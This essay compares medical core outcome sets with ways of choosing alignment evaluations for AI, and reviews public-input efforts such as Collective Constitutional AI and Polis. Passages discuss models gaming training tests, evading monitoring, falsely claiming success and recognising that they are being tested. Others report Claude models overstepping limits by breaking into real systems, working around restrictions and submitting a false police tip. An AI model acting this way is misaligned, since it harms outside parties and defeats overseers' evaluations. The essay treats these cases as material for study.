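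Still, the experts agreed more than Ojanen and colleagues had expected, and some of that agreement is doubtful. Ojanen and colleagues report "high" consensus, at 82%, on whether governments would severely restrict larger models for safety reasons in the next few years, but half of that 82% thought it unlikely and the other half chose the neutral option. They also report high consensus against continued reliance on industry self-regulation, which 80% opposed, but only one of the 19 respondents in that round came from industry. A survey can only show disagreement among the people who answer it, so an AI project would need enough users and developers to show where they differ.

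Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, propose four grades of consensus based on people's reasons as well as their scores.

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong | At least 75% agree, for shared reasons |
| Conditional | Scores vary, but people's reasons point to the same conditions under which the statement holds |
| Operational | 67–74% lean the same way, and the others have only minor reservations |
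| Divergent | Neither the scores nor the reasons can be reconciled |

They tested the grades on two panels of six experts in exercise training. On strength training, 60 of 159 items had strong consensus, 94 had conditional consensus and five had operational consensus. On endurance running, 11 of 143 items were divergent. Panels of six are very small for such narrow bands, because strong consensus needs five experts and operational consensus can only mean four of six, or 66.7% rounded up.

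The conditional grade is the most useful of the four but also the easiest to misuse, because "It depends on the person" can describe real agreement or hide a dispute. In this project, a single facilitator decided which differences could be reconciled. An AI project should let people from both sides of a disagreement confirm that they accept the stated conditions.

### A severe behaviour that only specialists rate highly

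No one appears to have held a consensus meeting on alignment evaluations, so how best to handle disagreement in one is a matter of judgement. Dropping disputed items is riskier here than in medicine. When arthritis trials ignored fatigue, patients still felt tired and eventually told the researchers. If no evaluation checks whether a model games its training tests, users may never notice the gaming, and so never complain that the check is missing.

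The two possible mistakes also have unequal costs. Suppose a test costs $100,000 a year, and specialists see a 2% yearly chance of the behaviour causing $50 million in damage, which the test would prevent half the time. The expected saving is 0.02 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $500,000 a year. The test would be worth running even if the specialists had overstated the risk fourfold.

However, this reasoning can justify a test for any imaginable disaster, as long as it is big enough. To limit the number of such tests, each voting group could reserve one place on the list for a behaviour that the others had rejected, provided it gave its evidence in writing. With users, affected people, safety researchers and domain experts voting, this would add at most four behaviours. The published list would mark them as reserved and show every group's ratings, so that readers wouldn't mistake them for points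 of general agreement.

A middle tier could include tests for attempts to evade monitoring as well as for emotional reliance, since evasion is more dangerous in an agent that runs code unsupervised than in a simple chat assistant. Each test in this tier should come with a list of the systems that need it, because developers could otherwise skip any optional test that might embarrass them.

The three unresolved behaviours might then have different outcomes. Users who don't mind flattery in small talk may still object to it when someone is making a decision about health or money, so a narrower item could win conditional agreement. Safety researchers might accept a test for refusals if it covered only plainly harmless requests. Agreement on gaming training tests would be harder to reach, since only 35% of users rated it critical and some of the rest may care more about other faults. If they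 still cared more about those faults after a demonstration and a discussion, the researchers could use their reserved place for it.

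## From an agreed list to tests that are used and revised

When the consensus meeting ends, the organisers have a list of behaviours to measure but still need tests for them. A clinical trial team that agrees to measure fatigue has to choose a questionnaire. Similarly, an AI developer that agrees to measure flattery has to choose a set of conversations and a way to grade them. If each team chooses its own test, readers still can't compare the results.

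### Choosing an instrument in medicine

The COMET Initiative worked with COSMIN, a group that sets standards for health measurement, to write a four-step procedure for this stage. *How to select outcome measurement instruments* (Prinsen, Vohra and colleagues, 2016) presents the procedure, which is based on a Delphi survey of 95 experts.

1. Define the outcome in detail, and the people in whom researchers will measure it.
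2. Find all the existing instruments.
3. Judge how good each one is and whether it is practical to use.
4. Recommend a single instrument for each outcome, after a consensus process that includes patients.

In the third step, researchers begin with content validity, meaning that the questions are relevant to the outcome and together cover all of it. If an instrument's content validity is poor or unknown, they drop it without checking anything else, because a precise score is useless if nobody knows what it measures. For the remaining instruments, they check whether the questions measure one thing or several, whether people get similar scores when nothing has changed, and whether scores change when the outcome does. Prinsen and colleagues had no patients on their panel, although 90% of its members wanted patients and other stakeholders to help make the final choice.

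The measurement of fatigue in haemodialysis patients shows why the procedure is needed. In *Patient-Reported Outcome Measures for Fatigue in Patients on Hemodialysis*, Ju, Unruh and colleagues found 43 different measures in 123 studies. Research teams had written 18 of these measures, each for a single study, and never validated them. Together the 43 measures covered 11 aspects of fatigue, and the most common, energy, appeared in only 19 of them. Two trials could therefore both report on "fatigue" when one had asked about energy and the other about concentration. The most popular measure, part of a general health questionnaire, had been tested in these patients only for reliability.

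Since no existing measure was good enough, the haemodialysis project made a new one. *Establishing a Core Outcome Measure for Fatigue in Patients on Hemodialysis* describes a workshop where 15 patients or caregivers and 42 professionals discussed its design. The new measure has three questions, about tiredness, energy and how far fatigue keeps people from taking part in life. These were the three aspects older measures covered most often.

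Ju, Teixeira-Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of a Core Patient-Reported Outcome Measure for Fatigue*, then tested the questions on 485 patients in the United Kingdom, Australia and Romania. Answers to the three questions were closely related, and scores agreed with those from an established fatigue questionnaire. When patients answered again a week later, the correlation between their two scores was 0.68 to 0.74. COSMIN's criteria require at least 0.70, so the lower figure is just below the threshold, though some patients' fatigue may actually have changed during the week. All participants spoke English, so the study doesn't show whether the questions work in translation.

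Almost five years passed between the San Diego workshop on dialysis outcomes and this validation. Some projects get stuck at this stage. According to *Core outcome sets and trials of nutrition and metabolism interventions*, the project on critically ill patients listed infection as an essential outcome but produced no agreement on how to measure it. *Patient-reported outcome measures for fatigue in patients with chronic kidney disease* (Hughes, Ju and colleagues, 2025) found 27 measures of fatigue in 97 studies of kidney patients who don't need dialysis. Only six of the measures had been validated in such patients.

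### How AI benchmarks measure up

Many AI benchmarks would fail the first steps of this procedure. For *Measuring what Matters*, the largest review so far, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts examine 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 78.2% came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only about 41% of all the benchmarks therefore had a widely agreed definition.

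About 36 of the benchmarks concerned alignment. Bean and colleagues single out this category for its often contested definitions, and give "harmlessness" as an example. They advise benchmark designers to state which definition they are using. That helps readers, but the designer still chooses the definition. If a panel of users and researchers had already agreed on the wording of an item and on examples of it, designers could build the test around them.

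Just over half of the papers in the review (53.4%) gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Under COSMIN's rule, researchers would probably have to drop most of the other benchmarks, because their content validity is unknown. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took all their test items from datasets that were easy to get.

These percentages depend partly on who reviewed each paper. When two experts reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review also ends in 2024, and most of the benchmarks measure capabilities, so the figures for current alignment tests could be better or worse.

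COSMIN's checks translate fairly easily into questions about an alignment test.

| Check | For a fatigue questionnaire | For a test of flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Do the questions cover what patients mean by fatigue? | Do the conversations cover the kinds of flattery the panel had in mind? |
| Reliability | Does a patient whose condition is stable get a similar score a week later? | Does the same model get a similar score on a second run, or with a different grader? |
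| Responsiveness | Does the score change when the patient gets better? | Does the score change when developers make the model more flattering on purpose? |
| Cross-cultural validity | Does a translated version work the same way? | Does the test work in languages with different rules of politeness? |
| Feasibility | How long does it take, and what does it cost? | What does it cost to run and grade, and what access do outsiders need? |

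AI testers have some advantages over doctors when checking whether a test works. They can run it thousands of times without tiring anyone. They can also train a model to flatter people and see whether the test detects the flattery, whereas a doctor could not make patients more tired to check a fatigue questionnaire.

### Two tests of the same behaviour

Suppose a panel puts "deceives users" on its list. One developer tests this by giving models coding tasks they can't finish and counting false claims of success. Another gives the model instructions from a company to mislead customers about refunds, and counts how often it does so. The figures below are invented.

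| Model | False claims of success | Misleads customers when told to |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5% | 40% |
| Y | 20% | 10% |

Both developers have measured deception, and each can truthfully say that its model deceives users less than the other's. An average would favour Y, at 15% against 22.5%, but that comparison is valid only if the two faults matter equally, and the panel never voted on that. Similarly, Mythos 5.1 did better than earlier models on one kind of honesty and worse on another.

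The organisers could check how serious the problem is by running both tests on, say, 20 models. If the tests rank the models in nearly the same order, either one will do. If the rankings differ substantially, the tests are measuring different behaviours, and the organisers should ask the panel whether it wants both. The haemodialysis team similarly compared its three questions with a longer questionnaire.

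Even with a single test, a small difference between models could easily be due to chance, such as when one model flatters users in 5 of 100 conversations and another in 8. With 10,000 conversations each, the same percentages would be strong evidence that the models differ. Only 16.0% of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Any agreed test should therefore come with a minimum number of conversations and a rule for reporting the margin of error.

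### How often researchers use the agreed sets

A good list with good tests may still go unused. Hughes, Clarke and Williamson (2021), in *A systematic review finds Core Outcome Set uptake varies widely*, reviewed studies of how often clinical trials measured core outcome sets in full. Full use ranged from 0% of trials for gout to 82% for rheumatoid arthritis. For eight of the 11 sets with such figures, at least one study found full use in 20% of trials or fewer. A short list doesn't guarantee use, since only 3% of trials used a set for spinal cord injury that had just one outcome. Researchers had checked the use of only 17 of 337 published sets, so it is unknown how often trials use most of them.

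Trials in prominent journals don't do better. Matvienko-Sikar, Avery and colleagues (2022), in *Use of core outcome sets was low in clinical trials*, examined 95 trials from five major medical journals. None reported using a full core outcome set, and 93 didn't report using one at all. For most of those 93, the researchers found no relevant set that had existed when the trial began. They found at least one for 31 trials, and in 23% of the comparisons between a trial and a relevant set, the trial had measured every core outcome anyway, at least approximately.

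Researchers who combine trial results have also been slow to use core outcome sets. *Assessing the relevance and uptake of core outcome sets* (Williamson, de Ávila Oliveira and colleagues, 2020) examined 100 reviews from Cochrane, which is known for rigorous summaries of medical evidence. In 40 of them, the reviewers complained that the trials had measured inconsistent outcomes. Only seven of the reviews used a core outcome set to choose their own outcomes, although a suitable set was available for 34.

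Delay explains some of this. In *Effects of Interprofessional Collaborative Practice in Older Adults' Hip Fractures Care*, a recent review of hip fracture care, 46% of the trials predated the core outcome set, even though the set was more than ten years old. AI developers test a new model every few months, so an agreed list could appear in their reports much sooner.

Even in rheumatoid arthritis, the best case, trials adopted the core outcome set unevenly. *Outcome measures in rheumatoid arthritis randomised trials over the last 50 years* (Kirkham, Boers and colleagues, 2013) compared trials published up to 1994, the year of the core set, with later ones. The table shows how many trials lasting less than a year measured all seven core outcomes.

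| Treatment | Up to 1994 | After 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs that slow the disease | 27% (9 of 33) | 85% (17 of 20) |
| Drugs that relieve symptoms | 4% (2 of 50) | 29% (5 of 17) |
| Biological drugs | No trials | 93% (26 of 28) |
| Rehabilitation | 0% (0 of 47) | 4% (1 of 27) |

The set was designed for drug trials, which helps explain the last row. One rehabilitation researcher doubted that the outcomes were relevant to the trials in that row. The set also required joint X-rays in longer trials, but several left them out, apparently because of the cost. People who build coding agents would probably be just as indifferent to an AI list written for chat assistants, and a single expensive test could stop developers from completing the list.

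### Why people don't use them

Many researchers hadn't heard of the set. Researchers from 13 teams that had run drug trials for rheumatoid arthritis without reporting the full set answered questions about it. Nine of these teams had been unaware of the set when they designed their trial, and one had measured everything but forgotten to report an outcome. Of the 25 responding teams that did report the full set, 24 had known about it. *In-depth qualitative interviews identified barriers and facilitators* (Hughes, Williamson and Young, 2022) also found that awareness and understanding encouraged use among 13 leaders of British trials.

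Researchers who know about core outcome sets don't always use them. In the survey by Matvienko-Sikar and colleagues, the most common barrier was that researchers preferred to choose their own outcomes, mentioned by 68% of respondents. Barriers reported in other studies include the lack of agreed instruments and the absence of patients when the set was developed. Among the Cochrane editors, 28 of 36 named problems of scope, such as deciding whether a set applies to a particular review. Three worried that using a set would leave authors too little flexibility.

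In AI, lack of awareness should be the easiest of these obstacles to fix. Thousands of teams run clinical trials, but only a few companies build the leading AI models, so contacting them all would be quick. Developers' preference for choosing their own outcomes would be a bigger obstacle, since they have a commercial interest in the results and may not have had a vote on the list.

### Who could require a list

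Funders of medical research have tried recommending core outcome sets. In 2012, a large British funding programme told applicants to include established core outcomes "unless there is good reason to do otherwise". Hughes, Kirkham and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the impact of a research funder's recommendation*, examined the 95 applications the programme received over the next four years through one of its funding streams. A relevant set existed for 24 of them, and seven of those applicants planned to use it. Some others may have searched for one without saying so, but the programme had no system for checking. The researchers suggest that funders ask applicants whether they have looked for a set, and tell the funding board when an applicant hasn't.

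Regulators probably have more influence, because companies need their approval to sell a drug. The US Food and Drug Administration endorsed the rheumatoid arthritis set in 1996 and the European Medicines Agency in 1998, and use rose soon afterwards. Kirkham and colleagues point out that some of the professional bodies behind the set had also advised the regulators. This makes it hard to tell how much of the rise was due to official guidance and how much to specialists who already agreed with each other.

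Most sets have no such backing. Saldanha, Dodd and colleagues (2022), in *Comparison of published core outcome sets with outcomes recommended in regulatory guidance*, found relevant guidance from either regulator for 38 of 98 sets. Typically, 70% of a set's outcomes matched something in the European guidance and 52% something in the American guidance, but many matches were loose. None of the 38 sets referred to the corresponding guidance, even though guidance strongly influences what companies measure. The organisers of an AI list could avoid this mistake by reading the relevant rules before they start.

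The European Union comes closest to having a regulator that could require such a list. Its AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and calls for "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks" (quoted in the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated*, 2025). Developers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. The code's safety chapter names four risks that developers of these models must assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation of people.

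The code requires developers to evaluate these risks but doesn't prescribe a common list of target behaviours or tests. A developer would probably test for flattery under the code only if it considered flattery a form of manipulation or another large-scale risk. European officials could recognise an agreed list as one way of meeting part of the duty to evaluate. They could also borrow the British funder's wording, so that a developer who leaves out a listed behaviour has to explain why.

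Large customers could act sooner than regulators. A government department or hospital group buying an assistant for its staff could ask every bidder for results on the same ten behaviours. Public institutes that test models, such as the UK AI Security Institute, could run the listed tests themselves and publish the results. These bodies couldn't force a developer to take part, but the developer's absence would be easy to notice beside its competitors' results.

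### Training to the test

A public list of tests gives developers specific targets. A drug can't adapt to the fatigue questionnaire, but a developer can train a model on conversations like those in the flattery test until it passes. This training is useful if the model stops flattering people in general. If it only learns to behave well in conversations that resemble the test, its score will improve but users won't notice any difference.

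A second, private set of conversations can show which of these has happened. Suppose a model flatters people in 40% of conversations on both the public and the private test. After further training, the figure is 5% on the public test and 30% on the private one. The rate has fallen by 35 points on the public test but by only 10 points in conversations the developer hadn't seen.

This complicates the medical advice to recommend one instrument for each outcome. Developers can easily train for a single public test, but if every tester keeps a separate private test, the results can't be compared. A reasonable compromise is to publish the definition, the grading rules and some sample conversations, and have an independent body write new conversations to the same specification for each round. The list of behaviours can stay public, since a developer who trains a model not to deceive people in any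 situation has done what the panel wanted.

Private tests don't help if a model recognises that it is being tested. Both system cards from September 2026 discuss models that reason about how graders will score them. Testers would so need to compare test results with samples of real conversations, which they could usually get only with the developer's cooperation and the users' consent.

### What a fixed list could miss

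Another worry is that developers will run the listed tests and stop looking for anything else. The usual reply is that a core outcome set is only a minimum. *Core outcome sets and systematic reviews* stresses that standardisation is "not intended to stifle innovation". For example, the haemodialysis measure's three questions are for every trial, but Medical Xpress' *Questionnaire-based tool measures fatigue in patients receiving dialysis* (2020) reports that treatments aimed specifically at fatigue will need a fuller measure.

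There is some evidence that reviewers look beyond core outcomes. Saldanha, Dodd and colleagues (2021), in *More than half of systematic reviews have relevant core outcome sets*, studied reviews funded by a US government agency. When a relevant core outcome set existed, typically 60% of the outcomes in a review's research question were not in it. But many of the reviewers may not have used the set, so this doesn't show what would happen if they were required to use it.

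Calling the list a minimum also doesn't give developers more time or staff for other tests. If a company has ten people testing alignment and the listed tests keep eight of them busy, only two are left to look for new problems. The organisers should therefore keep the list short and the tests quick to run. They could also ask developers to report what exploratory testing they did, so that a company that had done none would have to say so.

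Two Anthropic reports show what exploratory work is for. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

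In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

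A panel that met in 2025 might well have listed working around restrictions, which would have covered most of the October cases. It would have been much less likely to list recklessness by a model that wrongly dismisses signs that its surroundings are real. Few users would have thought of it, and a standard test could easily miss it, because a model that believes it is in a simulation is right if the test is simulated. Someone has to examine what models do when a test goes wrong, and the organisers need a way to add what they find to the list.

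### Revising the list

Medical researchers revise core outcome sets slowly, if at all. *A core outcome set for evaluating the effectiveness of mixed-diagnosis falls prevention* reports that developers who plan a review in advance typically propose one after three to five years, and it recommends four years itself. There is no specific guidance on how often to review a set.

Even a revision that everyone seems to want can take much longer. By 2013, more than ten years after patients raised fatigue with OMERACT, neither the American nor the European professional body for rheumatology had ratified adding fatigue to the core set. Kirkham and colleagues found that only 4 of the 19 trials in their sample published since OMERACT's 2007 recommendation reported on fatigue.

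Four years between reviews would be far too long for AI. If developers replace their models every three months, 16 generations would pass in that time. But parts of the list would go out of date at different speeds. People will probably still object to flattery and false reports in four years, whereas a test may be useless within months because every model passes it or has trained on it. Agents that act on real websites may also create faults that nobody had reason to consider when the panel last met.

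The organisers could replace test conversations every few months without asking the panel, provided each item's definition stayed the same. Once a year, the panel could review the list, rating only new candidates and items proposed for removal, which would take much less work than another full Delphi survey. Between reviews, a small standing committee with members from each stakeholder group could add a provisional item after a serious incident. The item would lapse at the next annual review unless the panel confirmed it, so that the list didn't become just a record of recent incidents.

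Frequent changes make progress harder to track. Whenever testers replace a test, they should run the old and new versions on the same models. Suppose a model flatters people in 20% of conversations on the old version and 30% on the new one, and its successor does so in 24% on the new one. A reader who saw only the 20% and the 24% would think flattery had become more common, when it had fallen from 30% to 24% on the same test.

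## How public input processes for AI compare

Since 2023, AI companies and non-profit organisations have run collective input processes, which gather views from the public or from users to guide how an AI system behaves or is tested. These processes did not use the medical procedure. Most were about how a model should behave, and only a few were about what to test.

The two questions can have different answers. Nearly everyone might agree that an assistant should be respectful, yet few would want testers to spend much time checking that it is. People may disagree about whether an assistant should discuss medication doses but all want to know how often it refuses. Still, an answer to the first question can influence the second. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec, the company's document on how its models should act, as a shared framework for training, evaluation and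 governance. If the public persuades OpenAI to change the Spec, the change may lead to a new test, though OpenAI decides whether to add one.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a US non-profit, trained a language model on rules that members of the public had voted for. Anthropic was already training its models on a "constitution", a list of principles for choosing between possible responses, which its staff had compiled. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how the two organisations replaced that list with the public's rules.

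The researchers recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. Participants used the online tool Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements. After 30 votes, they could add statements of their own. Participants cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant statements. On average, each remaining statement got at most about 140 votes.

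The statement "The AI should report illegal activity" was removed as irrelevant because a chatbot had no means of reporting anything. Two years later, Anthropic was testing whether models report their users' wrongdoing on their own initiative. An AI project should therefore keep its rejected suggestions and reconsider them whenever it revises the list.

Huang and colleagues ranked the statements by a score that rewards agreement across groups, then accepted them from the top down until they had 95 distinct ideas. They chose 95 to match Anthropic's existing constitution, partly because they expected training to work best with a list of similar length. The public constitution shared about half its ideas with Anthropic's. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often told the model what to do than what to avoid.

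The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo points) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo points) | 0 | 22 |

Elo points are based on people choosing the better of two models. On the usual scale, a 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the comparisons. This difference was barely significant. The model with the public constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, including age, religion and disability. Its answers to political questions were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of Americans of every political leaning. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model declining to give opinions more often.

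The public had decided how the model should behave, but the researchers chose all these tests, and none directly measures objectivity, which the public had emphasised most. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no way to measure how closely a model follows its constitution.

The experiment had several successors. The Collective Intelligence Project has built a platform where communities can create models from their own constitutions. Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) tried a process with more stages in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*. Members of the public discussed an issue online, software picked out the points on which different groups agreed, and GPT-4 turned these into draft policy clauses. Experts and the public then revised the draft before a final vote, which makes the process closer to the way a core outcome set is developed.

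### How Polis scores a statement

Polis first identifies opinion groups, meaning people who tend to vote alike. In the Anthropic experiment, it used a statistical method called principal components analysis to place each person on a two-dimensional map based on their votes. It then used k-means clustering to group people who were close together on the map, and found two groups.

For each statement, Polis then estimates the chance that a randomly chosen member of each group would agree. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, published by the organisation behind Polis, gives this estimate:

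(number who agree + 1) ÷ (number who voted + 2)

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half when nobody has voted, and stop the first few votes from pushing it to 0 or 1. Polis multiplies all the groups' estimates to get the statement's score. Suppose 80 people in group A and 20 in group B vote on two statements.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
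| First | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 77/82 × 5/22 = 0.21 |
| Second | 60 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 75% | 61/82 × 16/22 = 0.54 |

The first statement has more supporters, but the second scores far higher because both groups like it. A small group united against a statement can keep its score low, whatever everyone else thinks.

In the Anthropic experiment, the lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was 0.723. With two equally supportive groups, a statement needs about 85% agreement in each to reach that score. This is stricter than the common medical threshold of 70% in every group, which would give a score of 0.49. But the medical threshold refers to people who rate an item critical, while a Polis vote records only that they agree with it.

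Multiplying also lets high agreement in one group offset low agreement in another. Agreement of 95% and 55% gives 0.52, which is higher than the 0.49 from 70% and 70%, although a rule requiring 70% of every group would accept only the second pair. With five groups, a score of 0.723 takes about 94% agreement in each, so an organiser who copied the cut-off without accounting for the number of groups could end up with a very short list.

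### Groups based on opinions or on roles

The organisers of a core outcome set assign people to groups by role, such as patient or surgeon, before anyone votes, whereas Polis forms groups from the votes themselves. The Computational Democracy Project warns that scores can vary significantly with the groups chosen, and its page *Opinion Group* says there is no one right way to find them. Polis organisers can announce in advance how they will form the opinion groups, but not who will be in them.

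Opinion groups are good at revealing when people with the same role disagree, such as users with different views on how cautious an assistant should be. Polis would probably put the two sides in different groups if they also disagreed about related statements. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups*, participants can use the groups to see where they stand and what people who think differently believe, which is a form of feedback.

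Sorting participants into opinion groups can hide the views of a small number of specialists. If 40 safety researchers vote alongside 1,000 users, they make up less than 4% of the participants and may not form their own group. Their concern about a model that games its training tests would then hardly affect the score. A role-based survey would report the researchers' ratings separately. An alignment project could use both methods by fixing the roles first and then looking for opinion groups among the users.

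### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged how a chatbot should answer sensitive questions. They didn't read the Model Spec. Each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained the rankings. A reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

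The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that training rather than from the Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a researcher read the answers and drafted proposals. In the other, a model drafted them and tested which ones would bring the Spec closer to people's rankings. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. A Delphi survey would have sent the proposals back to them in another round.

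A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), came closer to letting the public design a test. It published the same participants' criteria for what a good answer to each prompt should do or avoid. People rated six ready-made criteria from −10 to 10 and could add their own. After cleaning, the full collection had about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, and the researchers used the criteria to score models.

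Only the person who wrote a new criterion rated it, whereas in a Delphi survey everyone would have rated it in the next round. This affects the scores because a criterion's weight is its average rating multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. If 16 people give a ready-made criterion an average of 4, its weight is 4 × 2 = 8. If one person writes a criterion and gives it a 10, its weight is 10 × 1 = 10, which is more than the weight of the criterion 16 people rated.

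Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. One prompt asked about the economic advantages of polygyny, in which a man has several wives, in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the answer to cover Islam or the effects on women. The short version keeps a criterion on gender equality and drops the ones about religion. Using compatible criteria makes scoring easier, but a developer who used only the short version wouldn't know people had disagreed. The researchers published both versions and say the short one often reflects the dominant views.

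To check the scores, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the prompts. They preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The scores matched the combined ranking for about 75% of pairs. The combined ranking is easier to match because it evens out individual tastes.

### Asking the public what to test

In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,000 Americans to help find risks that evaluations should cover, which is close to the question behind a core outcome set (*Participatory AI Risk Prioritization*, 2023). OpenAI agreed to consider and respond to the results. Participants saw two statements at a time and chose the one that mattered more for making AI safe. They could also add statements. The final pool had 136 statements, 92 of them written by the organisers.

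The winning statement began with the view that people should fully understand AI systems and continued, "Over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern." This combines two concerns, so the votes can't show whether people cared more about understanding AI or about relying on it too much. Organisers of a similar vote in medicine would normally have split the statement first. The Collective Intelligence Project recommended new evaluations for overreliance, and six participants who met OpenAI did talk about losing the ability to think for themselves.

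The five highest-ranked statements all came from participants. If authorship made no difference, the chance of this would be about 0.3%. Newer statements get fewer votes, though, so they are more likely to land at the top or bottom by chance, and the two lowest-ranked statements also read like participants' own words. Still, the result is a good argument for letting people add items and then having everyone vote on them.

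Many participants cared less about particular risks than about who would oversee AI. Oversight, understanding and governance were the three highest-ranked categories, and the Collective Intelligence Project concluded that the main concerns went beyond what evaluations can cover. A stakeholder panel on AI would probably give similar answers. Its organisers could pass these on to regulators even if they left them off the list of tests.

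Global Dialogues, one of two larger programmes the Collective Intelligence Project has since built, asks people around the world about AI every other month. The project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* counts seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, whereas *Democracy and AI*, its review of the same year, counts six dialogues with over 10,000 participants. Some results suggest behaviours to test. For example, 44.5% of people said they felt more certain of their beliefs after using AI and 4.8% said less certain, which is a reason to test for flattery. However, participants were reporting their own experience, not voting on what to measure.

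The other programme, Weval, is a free platform for writing tests. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* argues that no single organisation can write tests for every place and use, so communities need tools to write their own. In Sri Lanka, local groups used Weval to check what chatbots told voters before the 2025 local elections, and found that most models gave generic, irrelevant answers. In India, 20 medical professionals reviewed questions about reproductive and maternal health for a test in three languages.

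These tests can find problems that developers in another country would miss. But when every community chooses its own questions, the results are hard to compare, as clinical trial results were before core outcome sets. Communities could agree on a few behaviours to test everywhere, such as inventing facts, and write local questions for each.

### Who decides what counts as political bias

Several organisations have tested models for political bias, and the public had a different role in each case.

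Anthropic gives a model requests on the same issue from opposing political sides and grades the pair of responses on three criteria that the company chose. One is even-handedness, which means engaging with both requests in similar depth. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* also uses the company's own definition of bias, and its questions range in wording from strongly liberal to strongly conservative.

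In a study described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, over 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of answers from 24 models to 30 questions. They saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. The researchers themselves chose to measure slant, but they added some prompts that participants suggested.

On Weval, members of the public helped define what an evaluation measures. About 1,000 liberals, moderates and conservatives took part in a deliberation that produced 400 prompts and 107 grading criteria. The Collective Intelligence Project reports over 70% consensus across the political groups on what counts as bias. A medical consensus rule would normally require that much support for every criterion in every group, and the reported figure doesn't show whether this was the case.

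None of these projects let people choose between testing for political bias and testing for something else. The 2023 exercise with OpenAI did ask people to set priorities, but most of its statements were too broad to build a test from. A core outcome set for alignment evaluations would have to ask people to set priorities among outcomes specific enough to test.

*A Theoretical Framework for Adaptive Utility-Weighted Benchmarking* (2026) would give each stakeholder group its own weights for a set of measurements. People would choose between imaginary models, such as one that is more accurate and one that refuses less, and researchers would use these choices to estimate how much people value each quality. Unlike a rating scale, this forces people to make trade-offs. The paper presents a theory and doesn't report results from a working benchmark.

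AI Frontiers' *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?* proposes that a representative sample of the public judge hypothetical scenarios, such as whether to declare war. Testers would give models the same scenarios, and governments would prefer to buy the models whose reasoning was most like the public's. The public's answers would therefore affect sales. But the proposal treats resemblance to the public as the goal, and the public would not choose the scenarios.

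### Deliberation through AI

A vote on a short statement reveals little about why people agree or disagree. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* makes this criticism of tools like Polis and suggests language models could help because they can process people's written reasons. Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise describes AI as a partial solution to the old problem that discussions tend to become shallower as more people join.

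The best-known example is the Habermas Machine (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024). Participants wrote their opinions on a social or political question, an AI system drafted a statement of common ground, and the system revised it after participants criticised it. The research involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and found them clearer and less biased. Their views also often moved closer together.

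Some of this change in participants' views may be conformity rather than learning, as in a Delphi survey. A shared statement can also be too vague to help choose a test.

An AI mediator could be more useful for rewording a disputed item. At a consensus meeting, users and safety researchers could each write their objections, and the mediator could suggest a narrower version for the participants to vote on.

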